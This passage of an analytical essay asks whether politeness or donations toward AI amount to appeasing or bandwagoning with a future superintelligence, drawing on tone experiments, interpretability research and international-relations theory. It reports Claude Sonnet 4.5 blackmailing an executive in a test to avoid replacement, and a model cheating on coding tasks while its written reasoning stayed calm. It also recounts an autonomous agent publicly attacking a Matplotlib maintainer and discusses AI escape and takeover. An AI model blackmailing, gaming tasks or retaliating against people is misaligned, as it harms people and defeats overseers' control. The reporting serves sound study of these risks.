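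*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (December 2025) compared very friendly, neutral and very rude prompts on three newer models. Rudeness clearly lowered accuracy only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and only on some of the humanities questions. Tone hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. Combining the results across subjects removed most of the effect.

In Searchable's data on ordinary use, chatbots solved 24% of users' problems when the user was insulting and 35% when the user wasn't (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*). Chris Donnelly, who runs Searchable, thinks users would get a better experience by being less abusive.

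But people mostly swear at a chatbot because it is already failing. More than half of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Searchable's result could therefore arise even if rudeness had no effect. For example, if chatbots solve 45% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones whatever the user says, and easy problems make up 30% of the insulting conversations and two thirds of the others, the chatbots will solve 24% of the problems in the insulting conversations and 35% in the others. These invented figures match Searchable's result exactly.

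Rude messages may also be less clear. When Ross asked Claude about this, it replied that some of the apparent penalty for rudeness "may really be a clarity penalty", because angry people write in fragments and bury the task under complaints.

Together, the experiments suggest that tone has small and unpredictable effects on recent models. The researchers marked each answer separately, so they couldn't have detected a model that treated someone worse for an insult days earlier. If a model does give a worse answer after an insult, the most likely reason is that it learned from human writing, where insults tend to come before worse replies. A later model might learn the same pattern, but it would be reacting to what people say to it, not to insults they made to earlier models.

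### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what changes when the tone of a conversation changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. Then they fed the stories back into the model and recorded which internal patterns of activity went with each emotion.

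The patterns responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to particular words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose toward a lethal amount, the "afraid" pattern strengthened and the "calm" pattern weakened.

The researchers next changed the patterns directly to see whether they affected what the model did. In one set of scenarios, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Moderately strengthening "anger" also led to more blackmail, but when the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model told the whole company about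 the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

This research is better evidence for taking a model's treatment seriously than the tests of tone. It shows that internal states resembling human emotions can drive a model to harm someone, whether or not the model feels anything, which the research leaves open. These states don't always show in the text, so a user can't tell from a friendly reply which ones are active. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed.

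Some people have taken the research as a reason to thank their chatbots. In *Why Saying "Thank You" to Your Chatbot Might Actually Make It Work*, Machajewski (2026) suggested that praise might be "nudging the model into a functional state where it produces better work". This is possible, since what a user writes does affect these patterns of internal activity. But the researchers got their most striking results by altering that activity directly, which a user can't do. They tested blackmail, cheating and preferences between tasks, and didn't measure whether "thank you" improves an answer.

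The patterns are mostly "local", which is the most important finding for someone who hopes to be remembered. They represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is producing at that moment, and don't track how Claude feels over time. While Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the patterns represent the character's emotions, and they may go back to representing Claude's when the story ends. An insult stays in the text of a conversation and can affect later replies there, but these patterns show no sign of resentment building up over months.

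The research offers one point in favour of appeasement. The model got most of these patterns from its initial training on human writing, although later training changed which ones were most active. Human writing is full of gratitude and revenge. If developers keep training AIs on it, a future superintelligence might have something that works like a human wish to reward kindness and punish harm, though it would still need to know whom to reward or punish.

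### Rules against abusing chatbots

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company said it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, now or in the future. It was looking for easy ways to reduce the risk of harming its models in case their welfare matters, and letting them leave a distressing conversation was one.

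Part of the evidence came from tests before release, in which Claude avoided harmful tasks and "expressed apparent distress at persistently harmful user behavior", according to the company's report on the models, quoted in *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*. The word "apparent" matters because a model that has learned from human writing would probably write distressed replies to abuse whether or not it could suffer.

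Anthropic's rule against sustained cruelty to Claude builds on this. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced it on 8 October, and it took effect in November. Goa (2026) noted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the company enforces the rule with the same tool for ending conversations, and has never published figures on how often Claude uses that tool.

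As Goa's title suggests, the company hasn't settled who or what the rule is for. Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that there was a 15% chance a Claude model was conscious. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated its own probability at 15% to 20%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Donnelly instead supports the rule because contempt for chatbots may spread to the way people treat each other.

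None of these arguments mentions a future AI that takes revenge. Within days, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they supported bans on users who are persistently cruel to chatbots, but the question didn't cover their reasons. Someone could support a ban out of fear, or out of concern for Claude, children or public manners.

The way Claude ends conversations also shows that it holds little against users. According to AINews' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*, the user can't add to the old conversation but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message, and their other conversations are unaffected. Claude starts the new conversation with no knowledge of what happened, unless the user has turned on a feature that carries information over from earlier ones. Claude won't end a conversation if the user seems to be in danger of self-harm.

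Anthropic, however, can keep records and close an account, so a user who breaks the rule has to worry about the company far more than about Claude. Those records are probably the most likely way for a later AI to learn how somebody behaved toward a chatbot in 2026. For that to matter, the company would have to keep them for years, leave names attached and give the later AI access, and the AI would have to care how people had treated a much simpler system. If each of those four steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Even odds seem generous for most of them, since companies have legal and commercial reasons to delete old conversations.

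### An AI agent that struck back

The closest thing to an AI with a grudge appeared in February 2026. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to speed up part of Matplotlib, a very widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers learning to contribute.

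The agent used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on the internet for long periods with little supervision. It went through Shambaugh's past work, then published a blog post attacking him by name, in which it accused him of prejudice against AI and of blocking a good contribution to protect his own position. The agent later posted an apology.

In this case, an AI agent identified Shambaugh as the person who had crossed it, looked for material to use against him and tried to damage his reputation. The agent's anonymous operator, who eventually came forward and described the project as a social experiment, said no one had told it to do this. Its instructions included a personality description that told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. A language model playing a stubborn, wronged programmer can easily produce the sort of angry post such a programmer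 might write, which helps explain the attack.

The agent could pursue him because, unlike an ordinary chatbot, it had its own website and a saved record of its notes and personality, which OpenClaw agents reread whenever they resume work. It retaliated almost immediately, while the dispute was still open. This doesn't show that a different AI would resume the quarrel years later, and the apology suggests that even this agent didn't sustain it for long.

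Shambaugh worried, with some reason, about how other AIs would judge him. He imagined an employer asking a chatbot to assess his job application, and the chatbot finding the post and siding with a fellow AI. As with other reputations that models pick up from public text, the danger depends on what is on the web. A chatbot that searches for his name today will probably find many more accounts of an AI agent behaving badly than of a prejudiced programmer.

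Courtesy didn't help him. He closed the request civilly and gave his reason, but the refusal itself provoked the agent. To stay on good terms with it, he would have had to accept its code.

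## Whether this is bandwagoning with the AI itself

People who try to win the favor of a future AI may not have taken its side. Scholars of international relations have long argued, similarly, about when a weak state that befriends a strong one has really joined it. They have different names for several kinds of conduct that look alike.

### How weak states deal with strong ones

A state that faces a dangerous power can balance, which means allying with others against it, or bandwagon, which the political scientist Stephen Walt defined as aligning with the source of danger. A weaker state that bandwagons makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates its partner's misdeeds. It may hope to divert an attack onto somebody else or to share the spoils of victory. Walt thought states seldom did this. One reason he gave, in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*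 (1985), is that joining the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join partners who can't easily dominate you.

Randall Schweller quotes Walt's definition in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), but he thought Walt found so little bandwagoning because he looked only at states under threat. Many states join the stronger side without being threatened, because they want something. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain rather than for safety from Germany. Schweller would call giving in to a threat "capitulation" and keep "bandwagoning" for its everyday meaning of joining the side that looks likely to win.

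An appeaser doesn't have to join anyone. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) defines appeasement as making one-sided concessions to a challenger, or a potential challenger, hoping to avoid or delay a conflict. The appeaser may be the stronger party. Treisman's main example of success is the British Empire, which lacked the resources to fight every rival and so gave way to some. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) add that a state may appease to settle grievances, to calm a minor enemy while it deals with a worse one, or to gain time to rearm. They think Britain made concessions to Hitler mostly to gain time.

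States hedge when they don't want to choose a side. Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* describes how Malaysia and Vietnam avoid siding fully with either China or the United States, spread their ties widely and keep a way out in case things go badly. Kuik's list of everyday phrases for this attitude begins with "Just in case", the same words people use to explain why they thank chatbots.

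| | Who is on the other side | What one gives | What one hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning (Walt) | The most threatening power | Support and obedience | Safety, or a share of the spoils |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | The likely winner | Support, often cheap | A share of the gains |
| Appeasement (Treisman) | A challenger, perhaps a weaker one | One-sided concessions | Peace, or at least delay |
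| Hedging (Kuik) | Two or more rivals | Some deference to each, and some defiance | Insurance |

An act counts as bandwagoning under either definition only if it gives some real support to a stronger party that already exists and the joiner can reasonably expect something in return.

### The case for calling it the purest form

Most people who profit from AI are siding with a company. Someone who buys shares in an AI developer hopes the company will make money, and so does an engineer who joins a laboratory to get rich. Neither needs the AI to like them, or even to be able to like anything.

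People who appease a future AI in advance want the favour of the AI itself, not of the company that builds it. They would still want that favour if every AI company went bankrupt once the AI took over, and they could write a friendly letter to a future superintelligence while loathing everyone who works on AI. Their motive is self-interest, as it usually is in bandwagoning. This separates them from people who think that machines deserve to inherit the Earth and would support them even if it meant being destroyed.

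If an AI escaped from its makers, a shareholder would want it caught because the shares might soon be worthless, and an engineer would want it caught to keep their job. Someone hoping for the AI's favour would have a reason to ignore the escape or even help the AI hide. If siding with AI means preferring the AI to its owners when the two conflict, only the committed appeaser does so.

The test also shows that few appeasers are committed to the AI's side. Most people who say "please" to a chatbot in case an AI uprising succeeds would much rather it failed, and would presumably be very glad to hear that someone had caught the escaped AI.

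"Purest" can also mean that an act is unmixed with any other loyalty, or that it is a complete example of its kind. There is a good case that advance appeasement is pure in the first sense. Whether it is a complete example of bandwagoning depends on the patron, the support and the return.

### A patron that does not exist yet

In Schweller's historical cases, the state that bandwagoned always joined an existing power or coalition. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but the Allies decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March 1945 could attend the conference that would organise the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February. It knew who was asking, what they wanted, by when, and what it would get in return, while someone who wants to please a future superintelligence knows none of this.

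An existing patron can also accept an offer of support and pay for it. Louis XIV promised England £225,000 a year and some territory to join his war against the Dutch. If the French had stopped paying, the English could have stopped fighting. Someone appeasing a future AI has to do their whole part first, without any agreement from the AI.

A defender of the "purest form" argument can reply that some states join a side before anyone threatens or bribes them, because they believe it represents the future. Schweller calls this wave-of-the-future bandwagoning. The American diplomat George Kennan worried in 1947 that many people were drawn to communism mainly because they saw it as "the coming thing". Levandowski's church closely fits Schweller's description, and its name, Way of the Future, resembles his term.

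But communism in 1947 already had governments, armies and membership lists, so there was something to join, and people could see how strong it was. Someone choosing an AI to please has to pick the winner before any of the candidates has been built. It is easy to misjudge the winner even among powers that already exist. Japan dropped its neutrality after Germany's victories in May 1940, when the catchphrase was "Don't miss the bus", and Italy entered the war around the same time. Both joined what turned out to be the weaker side.

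Calling the conduct appeasement makes it less of a problem that the superintelligence doesn't exist yet, since Treisman's concept of appeasement includes concessions to a potential challenger. The term also describes the balance of power more accurately, because humans still run the world. Humanity as a whole is more like an established power watching a rival grow than a small country beside an empire.

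Treisman summarises Powell's model of a state in this position. The declining state doesn't know how much the challenger wants. If the challenger wants everything, the state should fight as early as possible, because it will only get weaker. If the challenger wants something limited, the state does better to concede it. A state that is unsure may make concessions for a while and watch what the challenger does, but this leaves it in a worse position if it has to fight later.

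Treisman adds that yielding is never rational if the challenger means to destroy you in a single round. An AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips would be such a challenger, and no concession would satisfy it. Appeasement might make sense for a society that could not safely fight an AI but could be confident that the AI's demands were modest. A single person can't fight a superintelligence, so giving way doesn't reduce their chance of winning, but it also doesn't help them if the AI's aims are unlimited.

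The British of the 1930s had a use for the time appeasement gained them, because they expected rearmament to restore the balance by the end of the decade. A donor who pays for faster AI development instead shortens the time people have to prepare.

### Where the money goes

Roko's AI demanded money and work, and both would go to human developers. Suppose that a frightened donor gives a laboratory $1,000 and an investor buys $1,000 of its newly issued shares. The laboratory can spend either sum on the same chips and salaries, so the donor and the investor have given the future AI the same help. The only material difference is that the investor now owns shares. The donor is therefore still funding the laboratory, even if the aim is to appease the AI.

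The donor's money helps the AI against people only if the developers lose control of it. The donor might answer that there is no other way to help something that doesn't exist yet. Supporters of an exiled king help him by paying a shipyard to build him a fleet, even though the shipbuilders keep the money. That comparison holds if the shipyard intends to hand over the ships, but AI developers generally intend to stay in charge of what they build. If they succeed, the donor will have strengthened the people who control the AI.

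In that case the donor has helped to create a strong power, which is more serious than joining one. Schweller quotes Machiavelli on the Venetians, who invited King Louis of France into Italy to gain a few cities in Lombardy, and ended up living beside a king they had made ruler of two-thirds of the country. Turkey's declaration of war, by contrast, changed very little, because the Allies were going to win without it.

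This can happen even if each person's choice makes sense on its own. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a hostile AI taking over, which would be as bad for each person as losing $1 million. A million people each have the option of giving $100 to speed up AI development. Each gift raises the chance of a takeover by one in 10 million, and the AI, if it takes over, has a 1% chance of sparing any given helper. (These figures are invented, and the 1% is generous.)

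| | Nobody else gives | Everybody else gives |
|---|---|---|
| You give | About −$99,100 | About −$198,100 |
| You don't give | −$100,000 | About −$200,000 |

Giving leaves you better off in either column, by about $900 or $1,900. But if everybody gives, the chance of a takeover doubles to 20% and each person is about $98,000 worse off than if nobody gave. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Small states face the same problem when each makes a separate peace with a conqueror, which is one reason to prefer Walt's advice to choose partners who can't dominate you.

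This is only a warning about what could happen if the basilisk became persuasive, and it applies only if the gift makes a takeover more likely. Courtesy doesn't, so a million people saying "thank you" wouldn't fall into this trap.

### What courtesy gives

Politeness to an AI may count as bandwagoning even though it transfers almost nothing to the AI. Schweller says that bandwagoning "rarely involves costs", so a gesture that gives little can still qualify. Kuik lists displays of full deference as the main means by which states bandwagon, ahead of soldiers or money. On that view, we should expect bandwagoning to include kind words to the powerful.

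A state that defers fully to a great power can no longer oppose it in public, though. A polite user can thank a chatbot and still write to a politician to ask for stricter rules on AI. Kuik describes this combination of selective deference and selective defiance as typical of hedging. Hedging is a much better description than bandwagoning for the person who says "please" just in case. It also fits how little effort they make, since people don't buy much insurance against something they consider very unlikely.

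Kuik also explains why governments that hedge almost never admit it. A government that announces a hedge reveals that it doesn't trust the other side, which may create the danger it wanted to insure against. Some chatbot users, by contrast, post the reason for their politeness online.

### Fear or greed

The frightened donor is a bandwagoner by Walt's definition, having aligned with the source of danger, but Schweller would call this capitulation instead. Someone who hopes for a share of a grateful AI's wealth comes closer to Schweller's idea of bandwagoning, since nobody is threatening them.

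A psychological account of appeasement suits fearful politeness even better. Keltner, Young and Buswell (1997), in *Appeasement in human emotion, social practice, and personality*, argue that human appeasement begins when someone expects aggression from another person and responds with submissive or inhibited behaviour. Embarrassment is a way of calming people down after a blunder, while polite modesty and shyness are "anticipatory" forms, which make aggression less likely. Saying "please" to avert a future attack is anticipatory. But submissive behaviour works by producing certain feelings in whoever is watching, usually someone in the same room, whereas a future AI would have to have those feelings about an old record.

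The best evidence that states can bandwagon out of fear is Schweller's own account of how wars end. When the outcome is certain, neutral states often "pile on" and declare war on the loser. Some want an unearned share of the spoils, and others fear that the victors will punish anyone who did not actively take their side. Their situation is nearly the popular version of Roko's basilisk, in which the AI is certain to win and punishes those who stayed neutral. Schweller also says that all forms of bandwagoning share a hope of gain, which is hard to reconcile with states that join out of fear, so his distinction between bandwagoning and capitulation is less clear than he suggests.

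A state that joined the winning side in 1945 could see that the war was nearly over, but the frightened donor sides with the AI before any conflict has begun, on the basis of a prediction.

Fear also produces unreliable allies. Schweller observes that a state forced to bandwagon tends to desert at the first opportunity. Napoleon took a third of Prussia's territory in 1807, and in 1813 Prussia joined the coalition that defeated him. A donor who gave only out of fear would never have been on the AI's side, and would likewise stop giving as soon as they learned that it couldn't carry out its threat.

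Great powers are not reliable either. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, which had made a pact with him and wanted to be left alone. Schweller thinks Napoleon would never have faced such a large coalition if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. Both conquerors suffered for it because the states they betrayed were strong enough to fight back. A superintelligence that broke its word to its admirers might have nothing to fear from them. Walt's warning about trusting a dominant power to stay benevolent therefore applies more strongly to AI than to any state.

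### Five people compared

The differences between appeasers are easier to see when we compare them side by side, along with someone who makes an explicit deal with an AI that is already running.

| | Addressee | Cost | Who benefits now | Expected return | Would it help a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened donor | The AI that would punish them | Up to all their spare income | Human developers | Escape from punishment | Yes, if it speeds up a project that loses control |
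| Church founder | The machines that will take charge | Time, legal fees, ridicule | The founder, through publicity | Kind treatment for people, especially friends of the machines | Yes, if it persuades people to give up control |
| Writer of an open letter | Any AI that reads it | Some time | Human readers, if there are any | Humanity's survival | Hardly, since the letter asks it for restraint |
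| Polite user | Whichever AI takes over | A few words | Almost nobody | Mercy | No |
| Party to a deal | One particular AI | The agreed payment | Both sides, if they keep the deal | A confession, or an end to sabotage | A little, though it gives up its secrecy |

Only the person making a deal addresses an AI that exists and can accept. This isn't bandwagoning, because today's AI is the weaker party, and it isn't appeasement in Treisman's sense, because the AI has to give something in return. In Redwood Research's scenario, the AI is the one tempted to bandwagon, hoping to please a stronger successor. The humans offer it a deal for the same reason Louis XIV offered subsidies, to keep a potential enemy from joining the other side.

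Turchin, the letter writer, is the least like a bandwagoner of the five. He speaks for humanity in something like a negotiation, and like an ambassador, he can be very polite to the AI without changing sides.

Levandowski, the church founder, has the strongest claim to have joined the AI's side. In *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, Kuik and Jamil (2024) summarize balancing as rejecting a rising power and bandwagoning as accepting it. Levandowski's church accepted the power of machines in advance, and it didn't ask anyone to pay an AI company. If the church had persuaded many people, it would have made a dangerous AI harder to control, which is the kind of real support that bandwagoning requires.

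The donor in Roko's basilisk is the best-known figure in this subject and would give an AI the most material help. But the donor acts under threat, gives the money to a company, and wishes no one had ever thought of the AI. If the "purest form" argument is about whose victory a person welcomes, the donor is a poor example of it.

### Whether small gestures lead to bigger ones

Courtesy could still matter if it led to larger favors. Someone who begins by thanking a chatbot might come to think of themselves as a friend of AI, and later give it money, argue against shutting it down or help it get around a restriction. Psychologists have studied this kind of escalation among people for decades.

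*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports the results of the classic experiment, in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser divided 156 housewives into four groups and asked them all for a large favour. Of those who had earlier answered a few questions about household soaps, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had received no earlier request. People call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Among women who had agreed to answer the questions but had not done so, the figure was 33.3%, which suggests that doing something matters more than promising it.

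The percentages fit groups of 36, so the famous gap amounts to 11 women. Later results have been much weaker, and according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, nobody has found such a large effect again. In its direct replication of the original experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

A small gesture can also lead people to do less afterwards. Campaigners complain of "slacktivism", in which someone who has liked a charity's post feels they have done their part. In *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) thought the person's motive might determine whether a small gesture leads to more action or less. The idea is useful here because appeasement is defined by its motive.

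In the first study, a research assistant approached students sitting alone on a Swiss campus. Some students read a story about helping an elderly person, meant to put them in a helpful frame of mind. Others read a story about someone trying to impress an interviewer, meant to make them think about looking good. The assistant then offered half of each group a badge reading "I support blood donation" and asked everyone to volunteer a few hours for a campaign.

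Among students who had read the story about helping, the odds of volunteering were about four times as high for those offered a badge. The badge made no clear difference among students who had read about the interview. Across three studies, a small first act generally led to more support when the researchers had encouraged a wish to help, but to no more support, or less, when they had encouraged a wish to impress.

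The evidence is weaker than that summary makes it sound. The first study had only 184 participants, and the difference between the effects in its two groups could have been due to chance. In a pilot test, the stories only weakly influenced people's motives. Agreeing to a gesture in front of somebody also proves little, since 68% of those who accepted a badge never wore it.

If the pattern is real, it suggests that fearful courtesy is less likely to grow than sincere courtesy. Someone who is polite to look good to a future AI resembles the students thinking about the interview. The theory behind the foot-in-the-door effect also supports this. According to that theory, a small act commits people most when they feel free to refuse and have no outside reason to do it. Fear of punishment is an outside reason, but concern that chatbots might have feelings is not. A future AI that wanted human helpers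 might therefore find more of them among people who showed this concern than among those who were afraid.

Research mentioned by Moussaoui and colleagues complicates this. Employees who helped their colleagues in the hope of promotion helped more before they were promoted and less afterward. Someone courting a superintelligence never gets a reward, or even a sign that they are being considered for one. An anxious person might therefore keep adding gestures because none brings reassurance, as sometimes happens with religious scruples. This seems possible for a few people and unlikely for the many who treat the idea as a joke.

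Making a declaration might change what a person believes. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write short essays. Those who argued for a position they opposed moved toward it, compared with those who wrote about something neutral. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people are supposed to relieve by changing the belief. That theory predicts a larger shift in people who feel free to refuse, but the researchers found no significant difference between them and people who were told to write. So writing seems to shift opinions, but perhaps for a simpler reason, such as people finding their own arguments persuasive.

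Someone who writes a warm welcome to future AI rulers as insurance may therefore come to mean it a little more. But changing an answer on a questionnaire is a much smaller step than giving money or labour to an AI.

Research on machines has mostly examined questions other than whether months of saying "please" make anyone more willing to help an AI against human interests. *A Matter of Height* (2025), a study of how a robotic object affects people's compliance, cites an experiment on a "robotic foot-in-the-door", in which both requests are part of an interaction between a person and a robot. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) examines how a chatbot's human likeness and people's empathy affect their willingness to help it. Both subjects are still relevant to whether AIs could recruit helpers.

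In all the experiments on escalation, someone makes a second request, but a future AI can't make one. Polite users today get requests mostly from companies, which want them to pay for a subscription, so any goodwill that courtesy creates is likely to benefit the company first. This could change as AI agents begin to ask people for things directly, such as a password or an exception to a rule.

The politeness surveys by Future, Talker and Ipsos can't settle the question, because they didn't follow people over time or record what else they did for AI. A better study would randomly assign some users to be polite to a chatbot for several months and others to write plainly. It would then test whether each person would give something up to help an AI, for instance by keeping quiet about a model's misbehaviour when reporting it would earn a small reward.

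Such a study would have to be large. If 1% of the plain writers helped the AI and politeness doubled that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Much smaller effects could still matter. If one in 10,000 fearfully polite people eventually gave an AI serious help, a million of them would include 100 helpers, and just one who worked at an AI laboratory might do real damage.
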